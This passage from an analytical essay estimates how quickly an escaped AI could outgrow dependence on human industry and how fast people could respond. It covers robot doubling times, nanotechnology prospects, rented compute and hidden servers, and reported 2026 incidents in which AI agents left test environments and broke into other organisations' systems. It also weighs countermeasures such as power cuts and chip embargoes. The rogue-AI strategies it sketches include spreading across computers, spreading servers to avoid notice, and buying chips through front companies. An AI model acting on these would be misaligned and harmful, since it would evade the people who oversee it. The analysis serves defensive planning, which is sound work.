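If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the number of robots grows eightfold in the first three years, eightfold again in the next year and a half, and eightfold again in the nine months after that. If this pattern continued forever, the periods would add up to six years, by which time the formula gives an infinite number of robots. Growth would have to stop before then. Forethought caps it at 100 trillion humanoids, the number that 5% of the sunlight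 reaching the Earth could power, and calculates that doublings would take hours or days by that point.

Forethought looks at animals to check whether that is physically possible. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it takes days or weeks as the limit for robots. But rats grow inside their mothers from ordinary food, whereas building robots requires mines, smelters and chip factories. Lower prices don't make concrete harden sooner or shorten the months a wafer spends in a chip factory. As in the two-industry economy, these delays would matter more as the rest of production sped up. After a few years of rapid growth, it seems plausible that the industry could double in a few months, but doubling in days would require machines quite unlike today's.

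The difference between these figures is easiest to see in the growth from 100,000 robots to 10 million. This hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 ≈ 100).

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time from 100,000 robots to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | 13 years |
| 1 year | The first doublings in all three estimates | 6.6 years |
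| 6 months | Binder's estimate with better existing methods | 3.3 years |
| 3 months | A year, halved twice by cheaper production | 20 months |
| 1 week | Forethought's eventual limit | Under 7 weeks |

If the industry started by doubling once a year and sped up at Forethought's typical rate, the same growth would take about four years and eight months. Most of that time would be spent on the early doublings, which are the ones that depend on factories people have already built.

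### The jobs that robots can't do

All these calculations assume that robots can do every job that production requires. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that growth would then rise dramatically, even if people still did all the research. It is harder to predict what would happen if robots could do only nearly all of the production jobs.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" restrain growth. Automation helps mainly by handing tasks to machines, which improve quickly. But if production needs every task, the ones still left to people limit total output. Suppose people do one task in 20 at the same speed as before and robots do the other 19 a hundred times faster. Output rises about 17-fold, and it could not rise more than 20-fold however fast the robots became.

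Binder uses the same limit to argue for rapid growth. If people had to do one task in 20, he says, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. By then, somebody would probably have found a way to automate the remaining task. Growing 20-fold takes more than four doublings, so on his figures there would be several years to find it.

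Millions of former drivers and accountants could take over the last task robots can't do if it is carrying boxes. They couldn't simply take over servicing a lithography machine, though an AI that talked them through each step would help. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an earlier review by Epoch AI, found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because of doubts about how quickly automation could happen and about physical bottlenecks. Binder has since done much to answer the doubt about bottlenecks, but his tables don't show when robots will be able to do the work.

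An escaped AI's economy could grow 20-fold and still stop within days if people refused to do the last task that needed them. This could happen in the economy of specialised machines that Lee expects. Fast growth might still help the AI win, because an economy that doubles every year can make four times as many weapons and other goods after two years.

### Oil, copper and chips

Mineral depletion would probably not slow growth much, because mining is only about 1% of output and even a large rise in its cost would add little to the total. Copper would be the hardest common metal to supply. Its ore now contains about 0.5% copper, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy five times as large, miners would dig ore half as rich with twice as much equipment per tonne. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though.

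Some rarer elements are harder to replace. Dysprosium goes into the strong magnets of many electric motors, and producing enough of it could mean processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Electronics also rely on gold. A reader who asked Binder about it had calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces.

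Oil would run out first. About 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain, and building a second economy the size of today's would use 0.7 to 1 trillion. Growing the economy to five times today's size would take more oil than remains. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5. Binder accepts a reader's objection that four hours isn't enough, so the doubling time would probably be longer than 1.5 years.

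Binder's critics worry more about chips than about metals. One argued that advanced chipmaking is so complex and slow to expand that it could become the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long waits by building more capacity. But he hadn't studied the question in detail, and he said he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

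An input-output table would treat a doubling of ASML's output of chipmaking machines like a doubling in any other branch of machinery, even though ASML has to wait for Zeiss to make the optics. Settling for older kinds of chip would ease this bottleneck.

The number of chips the robots would need is very uncertain. Binder takes a middle estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that one server with eight AI chips could control about 30 robots at once. Ten million robots would then need about 2.7 million chips. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. At the low end, the chips already in data centres would be more than enough. At the high end, the robots would need 270 million chips, and chip factories could easily become the slowest part of the system.

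### An AI with a small piece of the economy

An escaped AI would start with less than the whole US economy. Binder models an automated sector that starts from nothing and in which investors put a share of national output each year. If that share is 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. At 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. Cutting the investment 130-fold makes doubling take less than two and a half times as long, because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

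This looks encouraging for an AI with little money, but the model assumes that the new sector can buy anything it lacks from the rest of the economy. *AI 2027* makes the same assumption, and its robots don't have to supply all their own raw materials and energy until their economy is as large as the human one. An AI whose supplies people were trying to cut off would have to provide all its own materials and energy from the start.

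Suppose the AI in the two-industry economy owns all 100 machines and has 1,000 tonnes of steel in store, but doesn't know how to make steel. In the first year it uses every machine to build more machines and triples their number to 300, which is faster than the best steady rate. Then the steel runs out and it can't build another machine.

A stockpile of parts that robots can't make lasts longer if the parts are small, because more of them can be stored. An AI with 10,000 robots and enough chips for a million more could double its robots every year for more than six years before it needed a chip factory. With ten times as many chips, it could continue for about ten years. It couldn't stockpile enough steel or electricity to do the same, so it would make sense for an AI to learn to produce those first and stockpile chips while people were still willing to sell them.

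Being small is itself a problem, because some industries can't be scaled down to match. A company can't build a thousandth of a fab, or of the supplier network that an EUV machine requires. The tables leave this out and treat every industry as if it could shrink to any size, so that an economy a thousandth as big as today's would have a thousandth of a chip industry. An AI that wanted a complete economy of its own would need at least one of everything, including factories far larger than a few thousand robots could use or maintain.

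An escaped AI might do better to let human companies automate the economy for profit and take it over once they had nearly finished. Its wait would then depend on how quickly the companies got through the slow first doubling and how long they kept people in the last few jobs.

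## Whether nanotechnology or engineered biology could replace industry quickly

An AI with bacteria-sized machines that copied themselves from air and sunlight would not have to wait for robots, gear makers or chip fabs. The shortest estimates of how long an AI would depend on people assume that a superintelligence could design such machines and have working ones within weeks. To free the AI from people, the machines would have to reproduce without human supplies. They would also have to make new computers for it to run on or keep the old ones powered and repaired. Living cells can reproduce, but nobody has made anything that can both reproduce without human supplies and build or maintain computers.

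### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose calculations Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, proposed molecular machinery in *Molecular Engineering* (1981). It would hold a reactive molecule and press it against one chosen spot, so that a bond formed only there. Researchers call this *mechanosynthesis*. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists choose the ingredients, temperature and pressure that make the desired reaction likely. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, compares Drexler's proposed device to an industrial robot and to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

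Drexler's *Nanosystems* gives figures for mature nanotechnology, which the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) lists in a review of the field. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. A factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and could double its own equipment just as fast.

These speeds depend on huge numbers of devices. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so one device placing a million atoms a second would take 1.6 trillion years to assemble a kilogram. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would require about 5 × 10^15 devices, or 52 doublings starting from a single device.

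Drexler's mature factories would use rigid parts, which behave very differently from the proteins in cells.

| | Rigid molecular machines | Proteins and cells |
|---|---|---|
| What holds them together | Strong bonds throughout | Strong bonds along each chain, but mostly weak forces between its folds |
| How parts reach the right place | A stiff arm carries them, to within about a tenth of a nanometre | They mostly drift through water until they meet |
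| What happens when something goes wrong | The design tries to prevent errors | Cells make many errors and constantly repair and recycle their parts |
| What exists today | Simulated parts and a few experiments | Working cells, which people can modify |
| What they could make | In theory, computers and machines as well as copies of themselves | Proteins and, with their help, materials such as wood and bone |

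Proteins might lead to rigid machines. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that ribosomes make only proteins, but some of those proteins help to form bone, a much harder material. An AI could similarly use proteins to make its first tools for working with stronger materials. Drexler also prefers this route. Richard Jones, a physicist who agrees that biological materials are the more promising place to start, told Open Philanthropy he doubted they would lead to rigid machines.

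Official reviews did not settle whether the proposal would work. Open Philanthropy reports that the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said the speeds and error rates of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive. Drexler thought people might develop the technology within a decade if they invested heavily and agreed on how to do it. Three other scientists interviewed by Open Philanthropy expected it to take longer.

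### Ten months on diamond

Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build what Drexler had described. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complicated structures, then run many tools side by side. They expected to finish these stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

A computational physicist reviewed the project's publications in 2023 and found only theory and computer simulations. One typical study simulated a cage-shaped molecule that was meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. The physicist compared this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and then ripping your hand away. The carbon pair bonded easily to the diamond, but when the tool pulled back, tearing the pair off took less energy than leaving it behind. In the simulations, one version of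 the tool failed four times out of five and another failed every time, though the first version worked reliably in a later, more detailed simulation. Two tools could also fuse if they touched.

Only one team tried any experiments. Its leader was Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticised the idea. In 2008 his group began trying to image a diamond surface with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with an extremely sharp tip. After ten months they had a few poor images and switched to silicon.

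The atoms at the end of the tip often get knocked out of place. On silicon, a researcher can fix this by applying a voltage pulse or pushing the tip gently into the surface, which leaves fresh silicon atoms on the end. Diamond is too hard for that, so Moriarty's team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back, which was slow. Flat diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare, whereas silicon only needs heating to about 1,200°C and cooling.

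On silicon, the team built a tiny switch they could flip by pushing it with the tip. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. The physicist who reviewed it guessed in 2023 that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

### Eighteen carbon atoms

Freitas and Merkle have since got further. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they and their colleagues at a Canadian company placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface.

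The researchers did this by reversing the usual microscope setup. Tall molecules stand on a flat base, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms. The researchers lower a flat silicon chip onto one molecule at a time. Each molecule delivers its carbon once, and then the chip moves to a fresh one. A layer of hydrogen protects the chip, so the carbon can easily bond only where the researchers have removed some of the hydrogen. They lower the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to it, then pull the chip away.

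The first pair went to the right place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Three harder steps had success rates between 84% and 97%. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The team also made four-atom chains by adding a second pair on top of a first, a small step towards building upwards.

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes using the same tool on bare silicon. Without the hydrogen, the tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, and the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

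These results show that the carbon does not always stick to the tool, but they are a very long way from a factory. If every step worked 93% of the time, nine steps in a row would succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a thousand tries. A simple gear designed by Drexler has about 3,500 atoms. Placing them two at a time would take 1,750 steps, and each step would need a 99.96% success rate to give an even chance of finishing without a mistake. Correcting errors would help, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom after one failed step. The experiments also need a high vacuum and temperatures of −269°C or, for the silicon-removing tool, −196°C. People supply all the equipment, and none of it copies itself.

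### Whether a superintelligence would do much better

Defenders of the fast scenario reply that a small, underfunded project is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. One of them asked the physicist whether a million superintelligences might succeed within a few years, and put the chance of some kind of very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but only 5% for one made of diamond-like material. The physicist was also very doubtful about the diamond-like version, but more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible.

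They disagreed mainly about time. The physicist argued that it would probably take more than a few years, because an AI that relied on people in laboratories would have to work at their pace, and one that wanted to replace them would first need people to build it an automated laboratory. The defender thought people could do the physical work for the AI, and that it might have a specialised laboratory in less than a year.

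Past forecasts are a reason for caution. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Even a technology correctly predicted to be possible can take decades to build. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did.

A vast number of AI engineers might greatly shorten that sort of delay. Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Her critics expect it to take much longer, but even her estimate is longer than a few weeks.

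### What protein design has changed

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is protein folding. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and for decades scientists could not reliably predict the shape from the order of the chain's parts. Yudkowsky says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't do it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, predicted many structures very accurately. Yudkowsky had made only the weaker claim that a superintelligence could pick out proteins whose folding was easy to predict, since an engineer can choose which proteins to use.

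AlphaFold 2's success is a good reason not to call a problem impossible just because people have found it hard. It is weaker evidence that thinking can replace experiments, because AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. No such collection exists for molecular machines that nobody has built. AlphaFold 2 was also less reliable for some long, loose stretches of protein, and knowing a protein's shape doesn't show that it will work as part of a machine.

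Drexler (2024) argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the difficulty of designing proteins held up his 1981 plan for 40 years, and that AI has now removed this obstacle. He expects design to be the slow part of later stages too, with the pace depending on AI. But he writes that the chain of developments still to come "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices.

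AI-designed proteins still need testing. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs proteins that stick to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target, whereas researchers using older methods often had to screen thousands of candidates. But sticking to a target is much simpler than moving atoms around, and a molecular factory would need many different parts that worked together.

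Biology would also be a poor source of the AI's other need, a computer to run on. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that stayed in a few data centres would remain easy to attack, and that its computations could not move into living material. The second claim is too strong, since brains compute. But nobody knows how to run a trained AI on grown neurons, and an AI that moved onto them might think more slowly, which would weaken the case for a short window.

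An AI that kept its human-made chips might still use engineered cells, for example to make fuel for its generators or some of the chemicals it could no longer buy. It would then have several years, while the chips lasted, to work out how to make new ones.

### How fast the machines could multiply

Living things give some idea of how fast a machine could multiply once somebody had built the first one. Forethought notes that smaller organisms generally copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface for their weight and so can absorb materials more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build up a modern economy, so Forethought based its limit for robots on fruit flies and rats, which have brains and more complex behavior.

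The table shows how long one kilogram of machines would take to grow to a million tonnes, which is about 30 doublings, at each doubling time. Forethought gives only "hours" for bacteria and "days" for fruit flies, so the table uses assumed values of three hours and three days.

| What multiplies | Doubling time | From one kilogram to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's factories, in theory | Under 10,000 seconds | Up to three and a half days |
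| Bacteria | Hours | About four days |
| Fruit flies | Days | About three months |
| Rats | About six weeks | About three and a half years |

Machines that could rebuild industry would take years to reach the scale of industry if they had to be as complicated as rats and grew as slowly, even if a superintelligence invented them overnight. Forethought suggests that simpler machines might multiply first and then switch to building other things, either by a kind of instinct or on instructions from an AI. That would be faster, but the same machine would have to be good at both multiplying and building.

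Epoch AI calls biological growth rates weak evidence about AI, because it is unclear whether the two are comparable and people can always choose a different animal for the comparison.

### What the laboratory work would take

An AI can design a protein in minutes, but testing it takes much longer. Somebody has to order the DNA, which can take days or weeks to arrive, put it into cells and wait for them to grow. They then have to extract the protein and measure what it does. If the test fails, they have to find out whether the design was wrong or the sample was contaminated. Experiments with rigid parts have other delays, such as preparing clean surfaces and cooling the microscope.

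An AI could avoid some of this work with simulations, but accurate ones quickly come to need too much computing power. In one standard method of calculating how molecules behave, the amount of computation grows with the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms multiplies it by 128, and ten times as many atoms multiplies it by ten million. Defenders answer that an AI wouldn't have to simulate everything exactly, just as engineers can build a pipe that works without predicting every swirl of water in it. Critics accept this, but say that finding such dependable designs usually takes many experiments, as it did for the transistor.

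The carbon experiments support both sides. For the carbon to stay on the chip, its bond to the tool had to break before its bond to the silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the silicon bond was about 1% weaker, but in practice the tool bond nearly always broke first. A fuller simulation of the whole movement predicted this correctly, so enough computing might have replaced the experiment. But the researchers needed the experiment to know which calculation to trust.

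Automated laboratories can run far more tests at once than people can. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that its model GPT-5 had planned experiments for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the best one cut the cost by 40%. This took only six rounds because the laboratory tested thousands of mixtures at once. However, GPT-5 was improving a process that already worked, which is much easier than inventing a new kind of machine.

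The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI could save time in other ways. Instead of ordering many compounds separately, it could order a single bacterium that makes them all. It might also engineer bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that it could instruct them without waiting for a technician. Both ideas could save a lot of time later, but the AI would first have to get the bacteria to work, using the slow laboratories it was trying to avoid.

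Running tests side by side also can't remove the wait between Drexler's generations of devices, because each generation makes the tools for the next. In an invented example, five generations that each needed ten two-week rounds of experiments would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years. If a superintelligence needed only three rounds per generation and finished each in three days, the total would be 45 days. No known physics rules out 45 days, but it would require nearly every design to work almost immediately, in laboratories much faster than today's, and the 2025 and 2026 results come from much simpler tasks. A year or more seems more likely than a month, even for a superintelligence with excellent laboratories.

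An escaped AI might not have excellent laboratories. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden advance, unless it came from a large secret project. An AI in hiding would have to run such a project through human suppliers and technicians. The defender who thought a specialised laboratory might take less than a year was instead imagining a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants". In that case, people would probably have lost control before the first molecular factory existed.

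## What an escaped AI starts with and how fast humans can respond

The estimates of how fast robots and factories could multiply assume that companies keep buying, selling and building as usual. But people would be searching for an escaped AI, seizing its machines and refusing to sell it more. The number of machines it controlled would grow only if it added them faster than people removed them.

If a stock of machines doubles every *T* months, people can stop it growing by removing this share of it each month:

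1 − 2^(−1/*T*)

The share is 5.6% when the number of robots doubles every year, and 94% when the number of copies of a program doubles every week. Robot factories are also much easier to find than programs. Opposition would therefore slow an AI's industry far more than its software, and an AI with enemies would probably spread across existing computers before it tried to build anything.

### Money, chips and copies

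*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a 2024 analysis for METR by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, examines how far AI agents could multiply outside human control. No AI could do this at the time, but they found no decisive barrier to agents doing the work of thousands or even millions of people. They thought a small share of what criminals already earn online would come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which the agents could spend on computing power.

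An escaped AI with $100 million a year could rent about 3,800 AI chips year-round at $3 an hour each, roughly an eighth of the number in Meta's 32,000-chip training job. On Binder's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, eight chips can do the work of about 30 brains, so the AI could run about 14,000 copies of itself. His estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, so the number could be anywhere from 140 to 1.4 million.

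On the middle estimate, each copy would cost 80 cents an hour to run. A copy that earned $1.60 an hour could pay for itself and a second copy, so an AI that could do skilled remote work might not be short of money for long. It might have more trouble finding enough customers and chip owners who didn't ask who they were dealing with.

The chips would be fairly easy to hide. In standard eight-chip servers, 3,800 of them draw about 5 megawatts, not counting cooling. If they were spread over 50 sites, each site would draw about 100 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket uses.

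An AI that escaped in 2026 would probably start with much less, since METR thought agents inside AI companies were capable of only small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that these agents might want extra computing power because developers train them to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. An agent that escaped for that reason might have no plan for surviving afterwards. With $10,000, it could rent one eight-chip server for about 17 days. Growing from one server to 475 would take about nine doublings, or nine months if the AI doubled its servers every month and nobody found any of them.

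Even 14,000 copies of an escaped AI would be few compared with the AIs its developers still had. The several hundred million copies Karnofsky describes would run on the developers' computers, which the escaped AI would have left behind.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Every hour an escape goes unnoticed leaves people one hour less to stop the AI. In 2026, two AI companies learned how long detection can take, after agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. These weren't full escapes, because the developers could still switch the models off.

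In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated an earlier incident on 4 July, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training. The problem recurred two days after the fix.

Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which relies on Reuters, dates the attempt to leave the test environment to 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack that week and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Over the weekend of 18–19 July, OpenAI's staff began to see signs that their own agents had got out, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face therefore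 took at most five days to notice the attack, and OpenAI took nine or ten to notice the breakout.

OpenAI admitted in its report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had removed the intruder by the time it announced the breach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says AI helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes, including at weekends, when part of the attack took place.

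Anthropic took much longer to detect its break-ins. It started checking its own tests on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company told the victims on 27 July, and that neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case from January, about seven months after it happened.

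Anthropic then searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company has no legal duty to report an incident until it knows about it, and that few other developers could afford such a search.

An AI that was trying to hide would probably take longer to find. Anthropic saw no attempt to hide in its four cases, and it had records of what its models had done, which nobody would have for a copy running on a stranger's computer. But once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found three old incidents in a day, so a public warning from one company could greatly shorten the delay at others.

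Identifying the culprit could add to the delay. In its crisis exercise, RAND told players who was responsible about a week into the game. The organisers chose that timing, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would really take, but the Hugging Face case makes a week look reasonable.

### Cutting off power, chips and robots

People have several ways to hurt an escaped AI that depends on human industry. The times in the table are rough estimates, because no government has tried any of these measures against one.

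| Measure | Who must act | Time to carry it out | When it would affect the AI | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a known data centre | Its operator | Minutes or hours | At once | Other customers lose their service |
| Cut power to a group of data centres or a region | Grid operators, probably on a government's orders | About an hour after the decision | At once, or in a day or two with backup generators | Homes, hospitals and water pumps may lose power too |
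| Close all large AI data centres in a country | The national government and the cloud companies | Days | At once, but only in that country | Businesses lose their AI, and other online services may fail |
| Stop deliveries of AI chips | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Days to issue orders, months to enforce them | Over years, as old chips fail | Shortages and lost trade |
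| Stop deliveries of robots | Mainly China, where the largest makers are | Days or weeks | Over months or years | Delays in factories and warehouses |

Grid operators can cut power quickly. When generators froze in Texas in February 2021, the state's grid operator cut off about 10,000 megawatts of demand, as much as a hundred large data centres use, within roughly an hour to save the rest of the grid. But many homes had no power for days, and the state later counted 246 deaths from the storm and its effects. A utility could do much less harm if it could disconnect only the data centres, which is easier where they have their own substations.

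Closing data centres would harm people more if ordinary services also ran in them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, although CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes. A government could limit the damage by closing only halls full of AI chips, but even that would do more harm as hospitals and banks came to rely on AI.

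A big advantage of stopping deliveries is that nobody needs to know where the AI is. Restrictions can also start quickly. In August 2022 the US government told NVIDIA that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. But smugglers have since got many restricted chips into China, and an escaped AI could buy from them too.

A chip embargo would also do little to the chips an AI already had, half of which might still work after seven years. It could therefore stop an AI from growing, but people would have to combine it with something faster to shut the AI down.

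The same is true of robots, except that an AI with few of them would be affected sooner. If it needed a million and had 10,000, a halt to deliveries would keep it dependent on people for as long as the halt lasted. Governments could order a halt early with fairly little disruption, while robots still did little of the world's essential work. A later halt would be more disruptive because factories and farms would also need the robots.

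Supply cuts work best if governments already know who has the chips and robots. Chip makers could report their sales and add features to their chips that confirm where they are. Without such records, governments would have to spend the first months of an embargo finding out who has what, and an AI could use that time to buy up existing stock through its front companies.

All of these measures weaken if the AI can spread across borders. A country can cut power to its own data centres in an afternoon, but doing the same to a neighbour's would require the neighbour's consent or an act of war. Responders can therefore do the most in the early hours, when the copies may still be in a few places and one or two operators can switch them off.

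### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what could be done once copies of the AI were everywhere. Vermeer looked for measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI that is already close to winning and threatens both the government and humanity at large. It might also be able to keep running without human maintainers, in which case refusing to work for it would achieve nothing.

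The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

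Even the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation might not destroy the computers. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The power grid would probably suffer more, harming both the AI and everyone trying to fight it. The detonation would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

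Shutting down the internet would be less deadly, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. Twelve organisations run the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day. People rely on the names, but an AI could stay online by connecting to the numerical addresses directly.

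Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Cutting the busiest would slow an AI's copies and make it harder for them to coordinate, but traffic could still get through on other routes. The copies would also keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

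Vermeer's remaining option is to use other programs against the AI. He describes "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would track it down and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than his other options, partly because the hunters could have whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But nobody has built either, and a program free enough to beat a rogue AI might also be hard to control.

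Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't offer a reliable solution, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is much better. This is convincing for an AI that has already spread around the world, but we can learn little from it about one that hasn't, because he deliberately left out local measures. Where people can identify specific targets, he writes, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be a better choice than an electromagnetic pulse. Gruetzemacher, whose work on AI emergencies also separates early containment from desperate later measures, reviewed the paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected researchers would be.

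### How fast people have acted before

Carrying out an order may take only an hour, but somebody has to decide to give it, and other people have to cooperate. Past emergencies suggest roughly how long the whole process takes.

| Case | What the time covers | Time taken | Shortest window it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing US airspace on 11 September 2001 | From the order to land until civilian flights were down | About two and a half hours | Weeks |
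| Germany's nuclear shutdown in 2011 | From the Fukushima accident to an order to take the seven oldest reactors offline | Four days | Weeks |
| Covid-19 lockdowns | From the first public reports to stay-at-home orders or advice for about half of humanity | Three months | A year |
| The first Covid-19 vaccine to pass a large trial | From publication of the virus's genome to approval in Britain | Nearly 11 months | A year, if work starts almost at once |
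| The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals | From the report of the ozone hole to signature | Two years and four months | Ten years |

The fastest responses needed only one authority, which already had the power to act and staff who knew what to do. Ben Sliney, who ordered aircraft to land on 11 September 2001, was on his first day as national operations manager for US air traffic. He didn't have to invent anything or persuade another country, and pilots and controllers land aircraft every day. Switching off a data centre is similar, since operators can do it if somebody with authority tells them which one to switch off.

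The Covid lockdowns are a better comparison for measures that many countries have to take together. China closed off Wuhan in January 2020, but most of Europe and the United States waited until March, when hospitals were already filling up. Governments had no treaty and copied one another once they were frightened enough. They might do the same with AI data centres, although an AI, unlike a virus, could earn money for the people who would have to stop it and could lobby them to wait.

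Vaccines show how long it takes to develop a new defence and prove that it works. Scientists had worked on similar vaccines for years before Covid-19, and governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, it took until late 2021 for about half the world's people to get a first dose.

Treaties are usually slower still, and countries have to carry them out after signing. Rich countries didn't have to stop producing the main ozone-destroying chemicals until 1996, more than ten years after the ozone hole was reported. But diplomats can be quick when they have done the groundwork. In July 1963, after eight years of failed negotiations, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union took eleven days of talks to agree to ban most nuclear tests. The Cuban missile crisis had scared all three governments nine months earlier.

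How much of this people can do after an escape depends heavily on when they find out. If an AI's window lasted six weeks and people took ten days to find out, as OpenAI did, they would have about a month left. That is enough time to switch off known data centres and issue emergency orders within a country, but not for anything like the lockdowns.

If the window were a year and discovery again took ten days, there would be ample time for the lockdowns and just enough for the vaccine. If discovery took seven months, as it did in Anthropic's slowest case, only five months would be left. Governments could still copy one another's shutdowns, but they would not have time to develop and test a new defence.

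Seven months would matter little in a window of ten years. Countries could negotiate a treaty, wait for the AI's chips to wear out under an embargo, and rebuild grids so that data centres were easier to isolate. They might still waste the time, because a danger that grows slowly is easier to dispute, and the AI could do much of the arguing through people it paid or advised.

Preparation is the easiest way to speed up the response, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave governments a reason to start. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who helped to investigate the attack, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Deciding to close a data centre could take hours if officials have already settled who can order it, but the lockdowns suggest that it could take months if they have to work that out during the crisis.

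### Whether defenders could hold out

Better defences could also give people more time to stop an escaped AI, by making it harder for the AI to fend them off. This is the main hope in Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin accepts the scenario's premise of superintelligence but objects that only the AI seems to benefit from the new technology. In the scenario, cancer and ageing are curable by 2029, yet in 2030 people are no better protected against a disease than they were in 2025.

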